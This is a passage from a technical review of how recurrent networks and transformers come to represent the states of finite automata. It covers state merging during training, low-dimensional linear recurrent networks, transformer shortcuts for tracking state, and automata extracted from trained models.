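Here $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$ are the effective learning rates of the hidden vectors and the output maps. Training can remove an unwanted difference between the outputs by moving the vectors together, which lowers $D$, or by flattening the output maps so that the distance matters less, which lowers $R$. Both happen at once, and both speeds are proportional to $P$, so $D$ and $R$ fall in a fixed proportion and this quantity keeps its initial value:

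$$A_{\text{high}} = D - \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}R.$$

Substituting it into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{D\,(A_{\text{high}} - D)}{2N\tau_y}.$$

If $A_{\text{high}}$ is negative, $D$ falls to zero and the vectors merge. If $A_{\text{high}}$ is positive, $D$ stops at $A_{\text{high}}$, where $R$ is zero. The final squared distance is therefore $\max(A_{\text{high}}, 0)$.

For example, let $N\tau_y/\tau_h = 100$ and let $D$ start at 4. If $R$ starts at 0.1, then $A_{\text{high}} = 4 - 10 = -6$ and the vectors merge. If $R$ starts at 0.01, then $A_{\text{high}} = 4 - 1 = 3$ and the vectors stop at a squared distance of 3. By then the output maps no longer respond to the difference between them. Both histories lead to the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, so no error remains to move the vectors closer together, and the network has a redundant state.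 The lack of remaining error may also explain why the networks that Muškardin and colleagues built with redundant states kept them while being retrained to perfect accuracy.

If the targets differ after at least one continuation, the final squared distance is

$$\frac{A_{\text{high}}}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{high}}^2}{4} + A_{\text{low}}^2}, \qquad A_{\text{low}}^2 = \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,\langle\|dy_i^*\|^2\rangle,$$

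where the angle brackets denote the average over continuations. This distance is always positive. In the model, then, two histories can merge only if no continuation in the training data distinguishes them.

### Why short histories stay apart

A pair with identical targets merges if $A_{\text{high}}$ is negative at the start of training, which means that $D < (N\tau_y/\tau_h)R$. Both sides depend on the initial weights. Let $G$ be the average factor by which one application of the recurrent map changes the distance between two vectors. With small weights $G$ is below 1, so each symbol brings vectors closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that $D$ starts out roughly proportional to $G^m$, where $m$ is the length of the shorter history, and $R$ to $G^n$, where $n$ is the length of the shortest shared continuation. Putting these into the inequality and collecting all the constants into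 one number $C$, which depends on the architecture, gives the merger condition:

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}.$$

In the parity data $n$ is 0, because the network has to give an output immediately after each history. For two histories of the same length $m$, the shared continuations are all the strings up to length $10 - m$, so $N = 2^{11-m} - 1$. Nobody knows the value of $C$, but suppose it is 100,000:

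| Length $m$ of both histories | Shared continuations $N$ | $N \cdot G^{-m}$ for $G = 0.2$ | $N \cdot G^{-m}$ for $G = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 2,558 |
| 3 | 255 | 31,875 | 3,984 |
| 4 | 127 | 79,375 | 4,961 |
| 5 | 63 | 196,875 | 6,152 |
| 7 | 15 | 1,171,875 | 9,155 |
| 10 | 1 | 9,765,625 | 9,537 |

With $G = 0.2$, only pairs of length 5 or more can merge. The vectors of shorter histories have gone through fewer contracting steps, so they start far apart, and the output maps flatten before the vectors meet. With $G = 0.4$, no pair reaches 100,000, and the network keeps the whole tree.

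If the lengths differ, the shorter history determines $m$ and the longer one determines $N$. With $G = 0.2$, histories of length 9 and 10 share only the empty continuation, but $G^{-9}$ is about 1.95 million, so they can merge and help close the tree.

The advantage of long histories depends on the training set. Each extra symbol roughly halves $N$ and multiplies $G^{-m}$ by $1/G$, so $N G^{-m}$ grows with length only if $G$ is below about one half. With $G = 0.6$, the condition would favour short histories.

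The condition also implies that merging needs enough data, which raises $N$, and small enough initial weights, which lower $G$. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary between two kinds of solution. Networks on one side learned a complete tree and did no better than chance on strings of length 100, while networks on the other learned a finite automaton and made no errors on those strings. Both kinds fitted the training data, so training loss alone would not have distinguished them.

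### Correct, but larger than necessary

Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of histories that ended up merging. In every pair, the two histories had the same targets after all the continuations they shared in the data. For parity, the current output already identifies the state, so the histories in each pair are future-equivalent and none of the merges combined different states.

But many future-equivalent pairs never merged. The 2,047 training histories form about 1.05 million such pairs, so if the merger count comes from one network trained on all of them, only about a tenth merged. Mergers began only above a certain history length, as the condition predicts, but many pairs above that length also stayed apart. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that some of these pairs never came close enough during training for the two-vector model to apply.

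The final automaton therefore had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard minimization method, reduced it to the two-state parity automaton, which confirms that the extra states were redundant. A network can be correct at every length once it has merged enough states to close the tree into a finite automaton, and the remaining redundant states don't affect its outputs.

But parity is a favourable case. On other tasks, two histories can agree on every continuation they share in the training data and still differ on others. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that a finite learned automaton must match the task's automaton if the training data include every string up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. That length is not always enough. For example, the minimal automaton for the language of strings without 000 has four states, so their condition calls for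 training on all strings up to length 4. The histories 110 and 1100 are both acceptable, and no training string extends 1100, so merging them contradicts nothing in the data. But reading a 0 after 110 then leads back to the same state, so the automaton accepts 11000, which contains 000.

Two automata with $p$ and $q$ states are equivalent if they agree on every string up to length $p + q - 2$. Each redundant state in the learned automaton therefore raises the string length that the data would have to cover. For the parity network, minimizing the extracted automaton and testing on long strings provide better evidence.

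### Why the tree forms first

In the two-vector model, a pair with identical targets can only move closer together, but in the experiment such pairs first spread out into a tree. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the difference to unequal learning speeds. The vector for a history of $n$ symbols results from applying the recurrent map $n$ times, so a small change to the weights should move it further when $n$ is larger. If two vectors must both move in the same direction to correct their outputs, the faster one gets ahead and the distance between them grows until the slower one catches up.

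To allow for this, they changed the model so that it approximates the output maps around a fixed point instead of the moving midpoint between the vectors. In numerical solutions, pairs with identical targets first separated and then merged if their learning speeds differed, but only approached each other if the speeds were equal. Similarly, in the trained network, pairs with a larger difference in length were more likely to move apart by at least ten times the merging threshold before they merged. Pairs that first separated and later merged accounted for the whole fall in the number of states.

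The network thus memorizes the training strings before it learns the algorithm, but the separate states it has while memorizing do not necessarily reflect distinctions the task requires. Many of them arise because vectors that converge to the same point move toward it at different speeds.

### Other tasks and the limits of the theory

Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on tasks defined by random automata with one to seven states and found similar behaviour. In the example they show, the learned automaton matched the one that generated the task. They also got similar results with tanh units. When they added a jump to the output map, which breaks the continuity assumption, the results were noisier but comparable.

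The theory describes only how two nearby vectors affect each other. It leaves out interactions across the whole network, noise, regularization and the particular architecture. The linear approximation seems safe for merging pairs, because their linear term stayed at least ten times as large as the next one. The unknown value of $C$ is a more serious limit. Without it, the condition explains why more data and smaller weights help but can't predict the length at which merging starts. The argument also relies on a recurrent map that returns to earlier states, and van Rossem and Saxe found that it applied less clearly to a transformer.

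The model also cannot explain merging after the loss reaches zero, because the vectors stop moving when their outputs agree. It can still apply to the extra training in Merrill and Tsilivis's experiments, because a network can classify every string correctly while its loss is still above zero.

Gradient descent on formal languages does not always merge states exactly, and later work disagrees about how readily it finds exact automata. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages, and ordinary training failed to reach the correct solutions. Training even moved networks away from a perfect solution when they started at one, both with the usual penalties on weight size and with no penalty. Training did select perfect solutions when the objective was to minimize the combined length of a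 description of the network and of the data given the network. Van Rossem and Saxe trained on every string up to a fixed length, which leaves less room for overfitting and may explain part of the disagreement.

Changing the loss can also help networks learn exact solutions. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained small tanh networks to add two binary numbers one digit at a time. The network has to output the current digit of the sum and remember whether to carry a 1, so the minimal automaton has four states. According to Anselmi, ordinary training on such tasks typically gives only approximate solutions. With a modified loss, a network with two hidden units abruptly became an exact adder, even when trained on only 16 sums.

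Anselmi also proves that such networks stay correct on inputs of any length. Their hidden vectors lie in regions with gaps between them, and each update maps one region into the interior of another, so small deviations cannot build up. Vectors within a region can differ without affecting any later output. A network can therefore behave exactly like a finite automaton even if future-equivalent histories never reach identical vectors.

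### Linear networks and low-dimensional states

For recurrent networks without an activation function, mathematicians can analyse training much more completely. The question there is whether a network with many more dimensions than it needs will learn to use only a few. Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, study networks of the form

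$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C s_t,$$

where each input $x_t$ and output $y_t$ is a number and the state $s_t$ has $d$ entries. ($C$ is now the output weights, not the constant in the merger condition.) The outputs that follow a single input of 1 are $CB, CAB, CA^2B$ and so on. Because the network is linear, this sequence determines its response to every input.

A "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher" with $\hat d$ dimensions, using sequences of length $k$. If $d$ is greater than $k$, the student can match the first $k$ terms exactly and still go wrong on the next one, so fitting the training data does not ensure correct answers on longer sequences. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that the student nevertheless matches the teacher at every length, however large $d$ is, under these conditions:

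- The training sequences are long enough: $d > k > 2\hat d$.
- The matrix $A$ is symmetric in both networks.
- The teacher is balanced, meaning that $B$ and $C$ contain the same numbers ($B = C^\top$), and the student starts out balanced.
- Inputs at different times are uncorrelated, and the loss is the average over all possible inputs.
- Gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps and converges to zero loss.

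The proof turns the problem into one about probability distributions. Since $A$ is symmetric, one can choose coordinates in which it is diagonal, with entries $a_i$. Balance makes each product $p_i = C_i B_i$ a square, so none is negative, and one can rescale them to add up to 1. Then

$$CA^jB = \sum_i p_i a_i^j,$$

which is the average of $Z^j$ for a random variable $Z$ that takes the value $a_i$ with probability $p_i$. The teacher's variable takes at most $\hat d$ values. A known theorem says that the averages of the first $2\hat d$ powers distinguish such a variable from every other discrete one, and sequences longer than $2\hat d$ supply all of these averages.

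When the teacher is one-dimensional, its variable always equals some number $a$. The student's variable has mean $a$ and mean square $a^2$, so its variance is zero and it also always equals $a$. Every input then moves the student's state along a single line, even if the state has 200 entries. In general, the states that inputs can produce occupy at most $\hat d$ dimensions.

This minimality follows mostly from the assumptions of symmetry and balance. In a symmetric, balanced network, the directions that never affect the output are exactly those perpendicular to all the states that inputs can reach. Every reachable direction can therefore affect the output, so the network uses the minimum number of dimensions for whatever function it computes, both before and after training. Gradient descent preserves the balance, and the theorem also establishes that the student ends up computing the same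 function as the teacher.

Training from random weights near zero can make the assumption of balance approximately true, because it shrinks the difference between $B$ and $C^\top$ while their sum grows. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that, for a suitable teacher, this brings the student close to balance with probability at least 0.75.

Their experiments suggest that the result holds more widely. With a five-dimensional teacher and a 40-dimensional student, errors on longer sequences became small once $k$ exceeded 10, as predicted. For a linear student without the symmetry and balance assumptions, the threshold was also about twice the teacher's dimension, at about 20 for a ten-dimensional teacher. For gated recurrent units, which are nonlinear, it was about four times the teacher's dimension. These tests measured accuracy on longer sequences, so for the nonlinear networks they are only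 indirect evidence of a low-dimensional state space.

### Few dimensions can hold many states

A one-dimensional linear network can keep a running total of its inputs. Histories with different totals lead to different future outputs, so the minimal machine has infinitely many states, but the network can represent them all in one dimension.

In a complete version of the table that L\* builds, the rows are histories and the columns are continuations. Each distinct row corresponds to a state of the minimal automaton, but the minimal dimension is the table's rank. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which one can construct all the others by scaling and adding. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) gives the classical theorem that this rank is the size of the smallest weighted automaton for the task.

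*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) tests a finite example, tracking five independent parities at once, which takes $2^5 = 32$ states. Networks whose updates multiply the hidden state by the input solved the task with only five hidden units. If each unit holds 1 or −1 for one of the parities, the 32 states are the corners of a five-dimensional cube.

The linear theorem therefore sets no limit on the number of states, and it also does not apply to parity. With fixed matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, the output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and no weighted sum computes parity for strings of every length. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) describes a proof that a common class of linear sequence models also fails on parity because its transitions do not depend on the input. In van Rossem and Saxe's networks, the activation function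 lets a symbol's effect depend on the current state.

### When training keeps extra dimensions

The size of the initial weights matters in the linear theory too. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues found that students with larger initial weights needed longer training sequences to be accurate on unseen lengths. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025), Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues explain how large weights can preserve extra dimensions. Their networks learned to keep a running sum of a random signal, with older values gradually fading, a task that requires one dimension. With small initial weights, training strengthened a single direction in the recurrent weights until older values faded at the right rate, and the network's activity stayed close to one line.

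With large initial weights, the random recurrent matrix already contained the timescale the task needed. Training left this matrix almost unchanged, and the network learned to combine the many patterns of activity it produced. Bordelon and colleagues emphasize that the task does not force a low-dimensional solution, and they construct high-dimensional networks whose loss is arbitrarily close to zero.

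The choice of training data can also remove the preference for few dimensions. In *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) revisited the setting of a large student and a small teacher with a finite number of training sequences. They studied state space models, a family of linear recurrent layers used in some language models, with a diagonal matrix $A$. When the entries of $A$ start near zero, they usually grow slowly until one passes a threshold and starts growing quickly, which leaves $A$ with few large entries. But a training sequence with relatively large values near its end can make all the entries grow at once.

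Slutzky and colleagues prove that adding one such sequence, correctly labelled by the teacher, can turn a student that generalizes into one that fits its training data but fails on longer sequences. In a broader experiment, adding several of these sequences raised the error from 0.19 to 16.6, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent simply selects the smallest state space that fits the data. The teacher's solution also fits the extra sequence, so if it was the simplest before the sequence was added, it still is. No other fixed measure of simplicity could explain the change either. The proof covers only certain initial weights in a restricted setting, but the same effect appeared in experiments with larger networks, including some with nonlinear layers.

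*How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) drops another assumption of the earlier theory, that inputs at different times are uncorrelated. Correlation changes the downside of retaining past inputs, and whether retaining them is worthwhile depends on a single comparison between the task and the data. The paper's task requires one recurrent dimension and a path that bypasses the recurrence. Training creates this path when the network has a spare dimension, so the second dimension is then part of the solution and not redundant.

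Nonlinear networks trained on neuroscience tasks are often strongly biased toward using few dimensions. *KPFlow* (2025) finds that gradient descent changes a network's dynamics along only a limited number of dimensions, at every initial weight scale tested. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated and ignore the other. They trained networks from ten random starts at each of four initial weight scales, and all 40 learned essentially the same solution, with one line of nearly stationary states for each cue.

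Qian and Pehlevan found other solutions only when they penalized new networks for resembling ones they had already trained. The new networks kept the running total in oscillating activity, and on some tasks they outperformed the standard networks under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

Even the standard solution carried more information than the task required. A linear decoder could recover the strength of both signals from the network's activity, including the signal the network had to ignore. Some of the decoded information may reflect only the input arriving at that moment, and the result doesn't show that the network accumulated the irrelevant signal over time. But the correct output never depends on that signal, so a minimal state would not contain it.

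## How transformers track state without stepping through it

A transformer never has to compress its history into one vector, because later positions can read the vectors from earlier ones. We therefore have to decide which vectors make up its state before we can compare it with the minimal automaton.

### What counts as a transformer's state

A transformer keeps a key-value cache, which stores what its attention layers use from each earlier position. The cache is the closest counterpart to a recurrent network's hidden state, since the cache and the symbols still to come determine every later output. But the cache's lowest layer has a separate entry for each symbol read, so if we treat the cache as the state, a transformer normally has a different state for every history.

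A transformer can add to this cache but never remove anything from it. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study the consequences for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision and have no positional encodings, which mark each symbol's position. Such a transformer behaves like a finite automaton that never returns to a state it has left, so it can't compute parity at every length. On a long enough string of 1s, the automaton runs out of new states and has to stay in the same state, while the correct output keeps alternating. The constructions below avoid this limit by using positional information and letting the network's size or precision grow with input length.

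### Composing functions in a tree

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) ask how a transformer with few layers can reproduce an automaton that takes many steps. They work with semiautomata, which have states and transitions but no outputs. The task is to give the state after each symbol of a string of length $T$. A transformer with $T$ layers could apply one transition per layer, as a recurrent network applies one per symbol. They define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than $T$.

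The general construction works with functions instead of states. Each input symbol defines a function that maps every state to the next one. Applying two of these functions in a row gives another function, and a long chain of them gives the same result however we group it. In the first layer, each position combines its own function with that of the position before it, so the result covers two symbols. The second layer looks two positions back and covers four symbols, the third looks four back and covers eight, and each further layer doubles the span again. A string of 100 symbols therefore needs seven layers, and a string of a million needs 20.

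Mozer and colleagues describe the same procedure for parity. The first layer computes the parity of pairs and the second computes the parity of groups of four, so no layer has to maintain a running parity.

### Shortcuts of constant depth

For some automata, the number of layers doesn't need to grow. One layer is enough for parity. An attention head spreads its weight evenly over the string to count the 1s, and the feedforward network after it converts the count to "even" or "odd".

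Liu and colleagues extend this idea with the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that any finite automaton can be broken into a cascade of basic components, roughly as a whole number can be factored into primes. Each component in the cascade can use the states of the components before it. The basic components are memory units and simple groups, which are sets of reversible operations that cannot be broken down further. A memory unit holds the last symbol written to it, and an attention head can simulate one by looking up the most recent write. If the only groups involved are counters modulo a prime number, the automaton is called solvable, and a transformer can handle each component with one layer.

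For example, a transformer with two layers can compute the position and direction of a car on a circular track after any number of commands. Suppose "advance" moves the car one step in the direction it is facing, and "reverse" turns it around. The first layer finds the car's direction after each command by counting the reversals modulo 2. The second layer adds up the advances, each counted as plus or minus one depending on the car's direction, modulo the length of the track.

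The theorems also cover a walk on a line where a move into a wall has no effect. The first layer adds up all the moves, and the second finds the last time the walker was at a wall. The walker's position then follows from the moves made since. With $n$ for the number of states, the four main results are:

| Semiautomata | Layers | Size of the network | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | $\log_2 T$, rounded up | Vectors of $2n + 2$ numbers, feedforward width of order $n^2$ | None |
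| Solvable | Of order $n^2 \log n$, for every $T$ | Vector length exponential in $n \log n$; feedforward width up to doubly exponential in $n$, plus a part proportional to $T$ | None |
| Line with walls | 2 | Attention width of order $n$, feedforward width of order $T$ | Needs an operation that selects a maximum, or else a wider or deeper feedforward network |
| Non-solvable | No fixed number is enough for large $T$ | Any width polynomial in $T$, with numerical precision of order $\log T$ | Holds unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal |

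TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using majority-vote gates. NC¹ contains those that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve using simpler gates. Liu and colleagues expect the two classes to differ. The smallest non-solvable group consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects, those that take an even number of swaps.

The first three theorems show that there are weights that give exact answers up to length $T$, but not that training will find them.

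### More values than the task has states

A shortcut can be exact and still use far more internal values than the minimal automaton has states. A network that computes parity by counting 1s has to distinguish eleven counts (0 to 10) in strings of length 10, although parity needs only two states. The histories 11 and 00 are future-equivalent, but the counter gives them different values, 2 and 0. The number of values grows with the length of the input, and the feedforward network has to learn separately whether each count is even or odd.

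Redundancy in the tree construction has a different cause. Suppose a model must output where one of five objects ends up after a series of rearrangements. Two histories are future-equivalent exactly when they leave the object in the same place, so the minimal automaton has five states. But the tree also summarizes blocks from the middle of the series, and each summary has to work for every place the object could be when the block starts. Any two different rearrangements send the object to different places from at least one starting place, so the summary must distinguish all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rearrangements.

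Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, prove a general version of this for tasks in which every symbol is an element of a group. A summary that only has to be updated one symbol at a time can group states in ways that a summary that has to combine arbitrary segments cannot. One such grouping sorts states by which of the five places the tracked object is in.

Some shortcuts avoid this redundancy. In the tree for parity, each block either preserves the parity or flips it, so a block's summary takes only two values. How redundant a transformer's internal representation is therefore depends on both the task and the shortcut it learns.

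### What training finds

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random strings of length 100 from 19 semiautomata, training each model 20 times. For every semiautomaton, the best run at some depth predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new strings from the same distribution. Memorization can't explain this result, because training used at most about a million strings, a tiny fraction of those possible.

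However, the shortcuts were not easy to find. With eight layers, the best run on parity reached 99.7%, but the median run reached only 84.9%. For permutations of five objects, seven layers are enough in theory at length 100, but the best seven-layer run reached 32.8%, and passing 99% took 13 layers.

Liu and colleagues found that a four-layer network trained on a line of nine positions closely resembled the constructions in their proofs, though they don't claim that their networks learned those constructions. Some first-layer heads attended evenly to the whole string, and some last-layer heads picked out the most recent visit to a wall. Those last-layer heads gave no weight to anything before that visit, so the network discarded part of its history through attention, even though the earlier vectors were still available.

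The learned shortcuts failed when the inputs changed. Liu and colleagues trained parity models on strings of length 40 in which each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then varied the share of 1s without changing the length. The transformers became less accurate as the share moved away from one half, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors. Accuracy was lowest for counts of 1s that were rare in training, as we would expect of a network that counts. Fewer than one in a million training strings would have contained five or fewer 1s. Low counts did occur near the start of the strings, and the models seem to have learned to associate them with early positions, because randomly shifting the position labels in training improved accuracy on low counts.

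Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 symbols. Shifting the positions helped here too, but did not remove the errors.

Two changes together restored perfect accuracy. The first was a scratchpad, in which the training strings alternated between input symbols and correct states, so the model wrote down each state before reading the next symbol. The second was a bias in the attention towards recent positions. The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings, because the model could ignore the written states and keep its shortcut. With both changes, the model only had to combine the last written state with the next symbol, as an automaton does. The written state took only as many values as the automaton had states, but the training data had supplied those states, so the model did not discover the minimal state space by itself.

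### How language models track permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied the internals of language models that they had trained or fine-tuned to compose permutations. After each permutation in a sequence, the model had to give the resulting order of all the objects. Li and colleagues first worked out what internal patterns different algorithms would produce, then compared these predictions with what they found in the models.

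One of their tests uses two sequences that differ only in the first permutation. They run the model on one sequence, replace the vectors at the first few positions of one layer with those from the other sequence, and check whether the answer changes to match the other sequence's. The number of positions they had to replace would grow by one with each layer if the model applied one permutation per layer, but would roughly double if it combined permutations in a tree, because each layer would spread information twice as far. They also trained probes to read the current state from each layer.

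Li and colleagues found two mechanisms. The first closely resembles the tree. The second starts by computing whether the final permutation is even or odd, which a few layers can do by counting, and then uses a tree to work out the rest. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of a fully parallel solution. The mechanism a model learned varied from run to run, and models using the second were sometimes much less accurate on long sequences. Training on a suitable intermediate task could steer a model towards either mechanism.

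In this task the whole order matters, so the minimal automaton for five objects has 120 states. A block also has 120 possible summaries, so the tree is not redundant in the way it is when the model follows a single object. But a vector in a middle layer still doesn't hold the current state. After two layers, for instance, it holds the combined effect of the last four permutations. This vector is too coarse because it can be the same for two histories that lead to different states, and redundant because it can differ between histories that lead to the same state. If a probe fails to find the state in it, that shows only that the model has not yet combined enough blocks.

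*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers composing permutations learn largely isolated solutions for each sequence length, so what they learn at one length is of little use at another, whereas a recurrent network reuses the same update at every step. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) made the training data closer to ordinary text by turning permutation tasks into program traces in which print statements occasionally reveal the values of variables. Linear recurrent networks capable of tracking the state learned to predict these traces, but transformers still failed.

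### When only part of the state survives

A transformer that loses track of the exact state may still keep part of it. Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers to name the running product of a sequence of group elements. On the 12 even permutations of four objects, the models were exact only for the first few symbols. For positions 17 to 100, one model named the correct permutation 24.98% of the time, but its answer fell in the correct class, out of three, 99.96% of the time. Each class has four members, and the model gave them almost equal probability, which explains the 24.98%. Linear probes could recover the class from the hidden vectors but did little better than chance at telling its members apart.

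Zhang and Li prove that, for three or more inputs from a group, knowing how many times each element occurs but not the order is enough to determine which of these classes the result belongs to, and nothing finer. For example, if we know which permutations of four objects someone applied but not their order, we can always tell whether the result is even or odd, but not in general which of the 12 even or 12 odd permutations it is. Shuffling the earlier inputs changed the transformers' predictions very little, which suggests that they mostly ignored order past the first few symbols.

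Such a model can be both redundant and too coarse. If it counts how often each element has occurred, it distinguishes far more histories than the three classes require, but the counts can't separate states that depend on order.

Longer training did not fix this. After five million updates on all 24 permutations of four objects, a model was still reliable only for the first nine symbols. Beyond that range, it correctly predicted whether the permutation was even or odd 99.67% of the time, and when that prediction was right, it identified the exact permutation about one time in 12. Depth probably matters more. Liu and colleagues' best four-layer run on the same group reached 27.1% accuracy, and their best 14-layer run was essentially perfect, though they used a different set of input permutations.

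Recurrent networks learned differently. On the 60 even permutations of five objects, all six of Zhang and Li's recurrent networks first learned to distinguish 20 classes of three states each, and later came close to tracking the state exactly. These classes can be updated one symbol at a time, but the classes of two segments can't be combined to give the class of the whole sequence. No useful coarse summary of this group can be combined across segments, and the transformers were at chance beyond the range in which they tracked the state exactly.

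### Automata extracted from transformers

In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied Weiss and colleagues' L\* method to small one-layer transformers. When searching for counterexamples, they treated the final layer's vector at the current position as the state.

They first trained the transformers to predict which symbols could come next, using only strings that belonged to the language. Four of the languages have a state for strings that have already broken a rule, and for three of these the extracted machine lacked that state. One of them consists of repetitions of 01 and needs three states, but the extracted machine had two and stayed in its current state after an illegal symbol. This two-state machine matched the transformer almost perfectly on random strings of about 100 symbols, while the correct machine matched it very poorly. The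 transformer had merged histories that the full language separates, but the training data didn't require it to separate them because no training string contained an illegal symbol.

Adriaensen and Maene then trained transformers on random strings to output the state itself. For nearly all of them, the extracted machine was the minimal one. The exceptions were one transformer trained on parity and two trained on brackets nested up to two deep, where extraction ran out of time and returned a large machine. As with recurrent networks, this result describes the transformers' outputs and doesn't show how many states they use internally.

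Inspecting the vectors directly is more informative. Where a transformer generalized well, the final-layer vectors for histories that lead to the same state usually pointed in a common direction. For languages that depend on whether the length is a multiple of 2 or 3, this held only at lengths seen in training, and for parity it never held.

Even the successful models eventually merged states that should have stayed separate. In the language of strings containing only 1s, a single 0 makes a string unacceptable, whatever follows. But attention averages over the string, so the influence of one symbol shrinks as the string grows. After a 0 followed by enough 1s, the transformer treated the string as if it contained only 1s.

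Van Rossem and Saxe looked for gradual merging of states during training, as they had in recurrent networks. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction, which means subtracting one number from another and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. They counted distinct states separately in the hidden vectors and in the attention matrix, which records how much weight each position gives to the others. The count in the attention matrix rose and then fell, much as it does in a recurrent network. The hidden vectors showed no clear pattern of merging.

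This is consistent with the walk with walls, where attention discarded history that remained in the stored vectors. But two inputs can have identical attention patterns and different answers, because the patterns determine only which positions the network reads, and the information at those positions can differ. Modular subtraction also has inputs of fixed length, so it can't show whether merging would create a loop that works for longer strings. Van Rossem and Saxe say it is unclear how a transformer would build an algorithm from such mergers.

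### Removing written steps and repeating layers

A scratchpad makes a transformer step through states explicitly. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write every intermediate state of a semiautomaton, then to answer with fewer and fewer of those states written down. Four-layer models succeeded on some tasks with 15 to 25 steps, so they had too few layers to compute one step per layer. Wide networks also did better than deep ones with the same number of parameters.

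As the written states disappeared, the models became less accurate on inputs from a different distribution, which suggests that they had replaced stepping with a shortcut. Counters modulo a prime number were the hardest to internalize. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this is because a transformer can represent other counters more compactly. For example, a counter modulo 6 splits into a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3, while a counter modulo 7 doesn't split.

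A transformer can also get more steps by running the same layers repeatedly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained a two-layer block that looped once per input symbol. Each input described a small automaton with four, six or eight states, followed by the symbols it had to process. The models worked step by step, with the answer for position $k$ first becoming correct at loop $k$.

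Zhou and colleagues tested this by swapping a single vector. They took two inputs with the same automaton that differed only in their first eight symbols, which led to different states. At loop 8, they copied the vector at position 8 from one run into the other. In all ten models and for all 237 pairs where the swap should have made a difference, the remaining 24 positions then exactly followed the states of the input the vector came from. At loop 8, then, this vector carried everything the later computation needed from the first eight symbols, even though the model could still attend to the earlier positions.

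This is much closer to a recurrent hidden state than anything found in the ordinary transformers. It doesn't establish that the vector is minimal, and Zhou and colleagues say the swap doesn't show that each state has a unique code. Many vectors could represent the same state and all pass the test. Testing for redundancy would require comparing vectors from different histories that lead to the same state.

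### Does the final layer hold the minimal state?

A defender of minimality could accept all this and reply that the intermediate layers are only working space. On this view, a shortcut may use counts and blocks in those layers, but its final layer holds the minimal state, so that is the layer to compare with the automaton.

Liu and colleagues' tree construction supports the reply. Before the input, it places a function that sends every state to the start state. By the last layer, each position has combined this function with all the symbols so far, so the result identifies a single state. When the task is to track one object among five, the middle layers may distinguish 120 functions, but the last layer distinguishes only the object's five possible places. The common directions that Adriaensen and Maene found in the final layers of their better models also support the reply.

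But those models had to output the correct state, so their final layers had to separate the states. They didn't have to discard other information, because the output depends only on certain directions in the final vector, and the vector can vary in other directions without changing the answer. Ordinary transformers also add each layer's result to the vector they already have, so information about the input can easily survive to the final layer.

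Another problem with the reply is that an automaton carries its state forward, but in an ordinary transformer later positions don't use the final layer's vectors. Attention in each layer uses vectors from the layer below, so the final result at position 8 isn't used to compute the result at position 9. It affects later positions only if the model outputs its answer and reads it back as input, as with a scratchpad. Even if the final layer had exactly one vector per state, the model would therefore still fail on rare counts and longer strings, because those failures come from the intermediate quantities.

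Looped models let us measure the difference between holding an answer and carrying a state, because later loops use earlier results. Zhou and colleagues trained some models that kept their answers correct long after computing them. When they froze each position's vector at the loop where its answer first appeared, accuracy on the final state and output fell from 100% to about 4%. Freezing them four loops later did no harm. So the answer could be read from the vector before the rest of the computation could use that vector as a state.

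The final layer also doesn't have to hold the full state when the task requires less. In the walk on five positions, a transformer trained to predict the next move could give positions 2, 3 and 4 the same final vector without making any errors, since it can recompute the position at the next step. If its final layer separates those three positions, it keeps a distinction that its current output doesn't need.

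## Belief states in transformers trained on random processes

In the walk on five positions, as in Othello, every move is visible, so the history of moves always determines the position. In many random processes the state is hidden, and the symbols give only partial evidence about it. A model of such a process has to learn the probability of each continuation, not just which continuations are legal, so it has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is.

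### Inferring a hidden state

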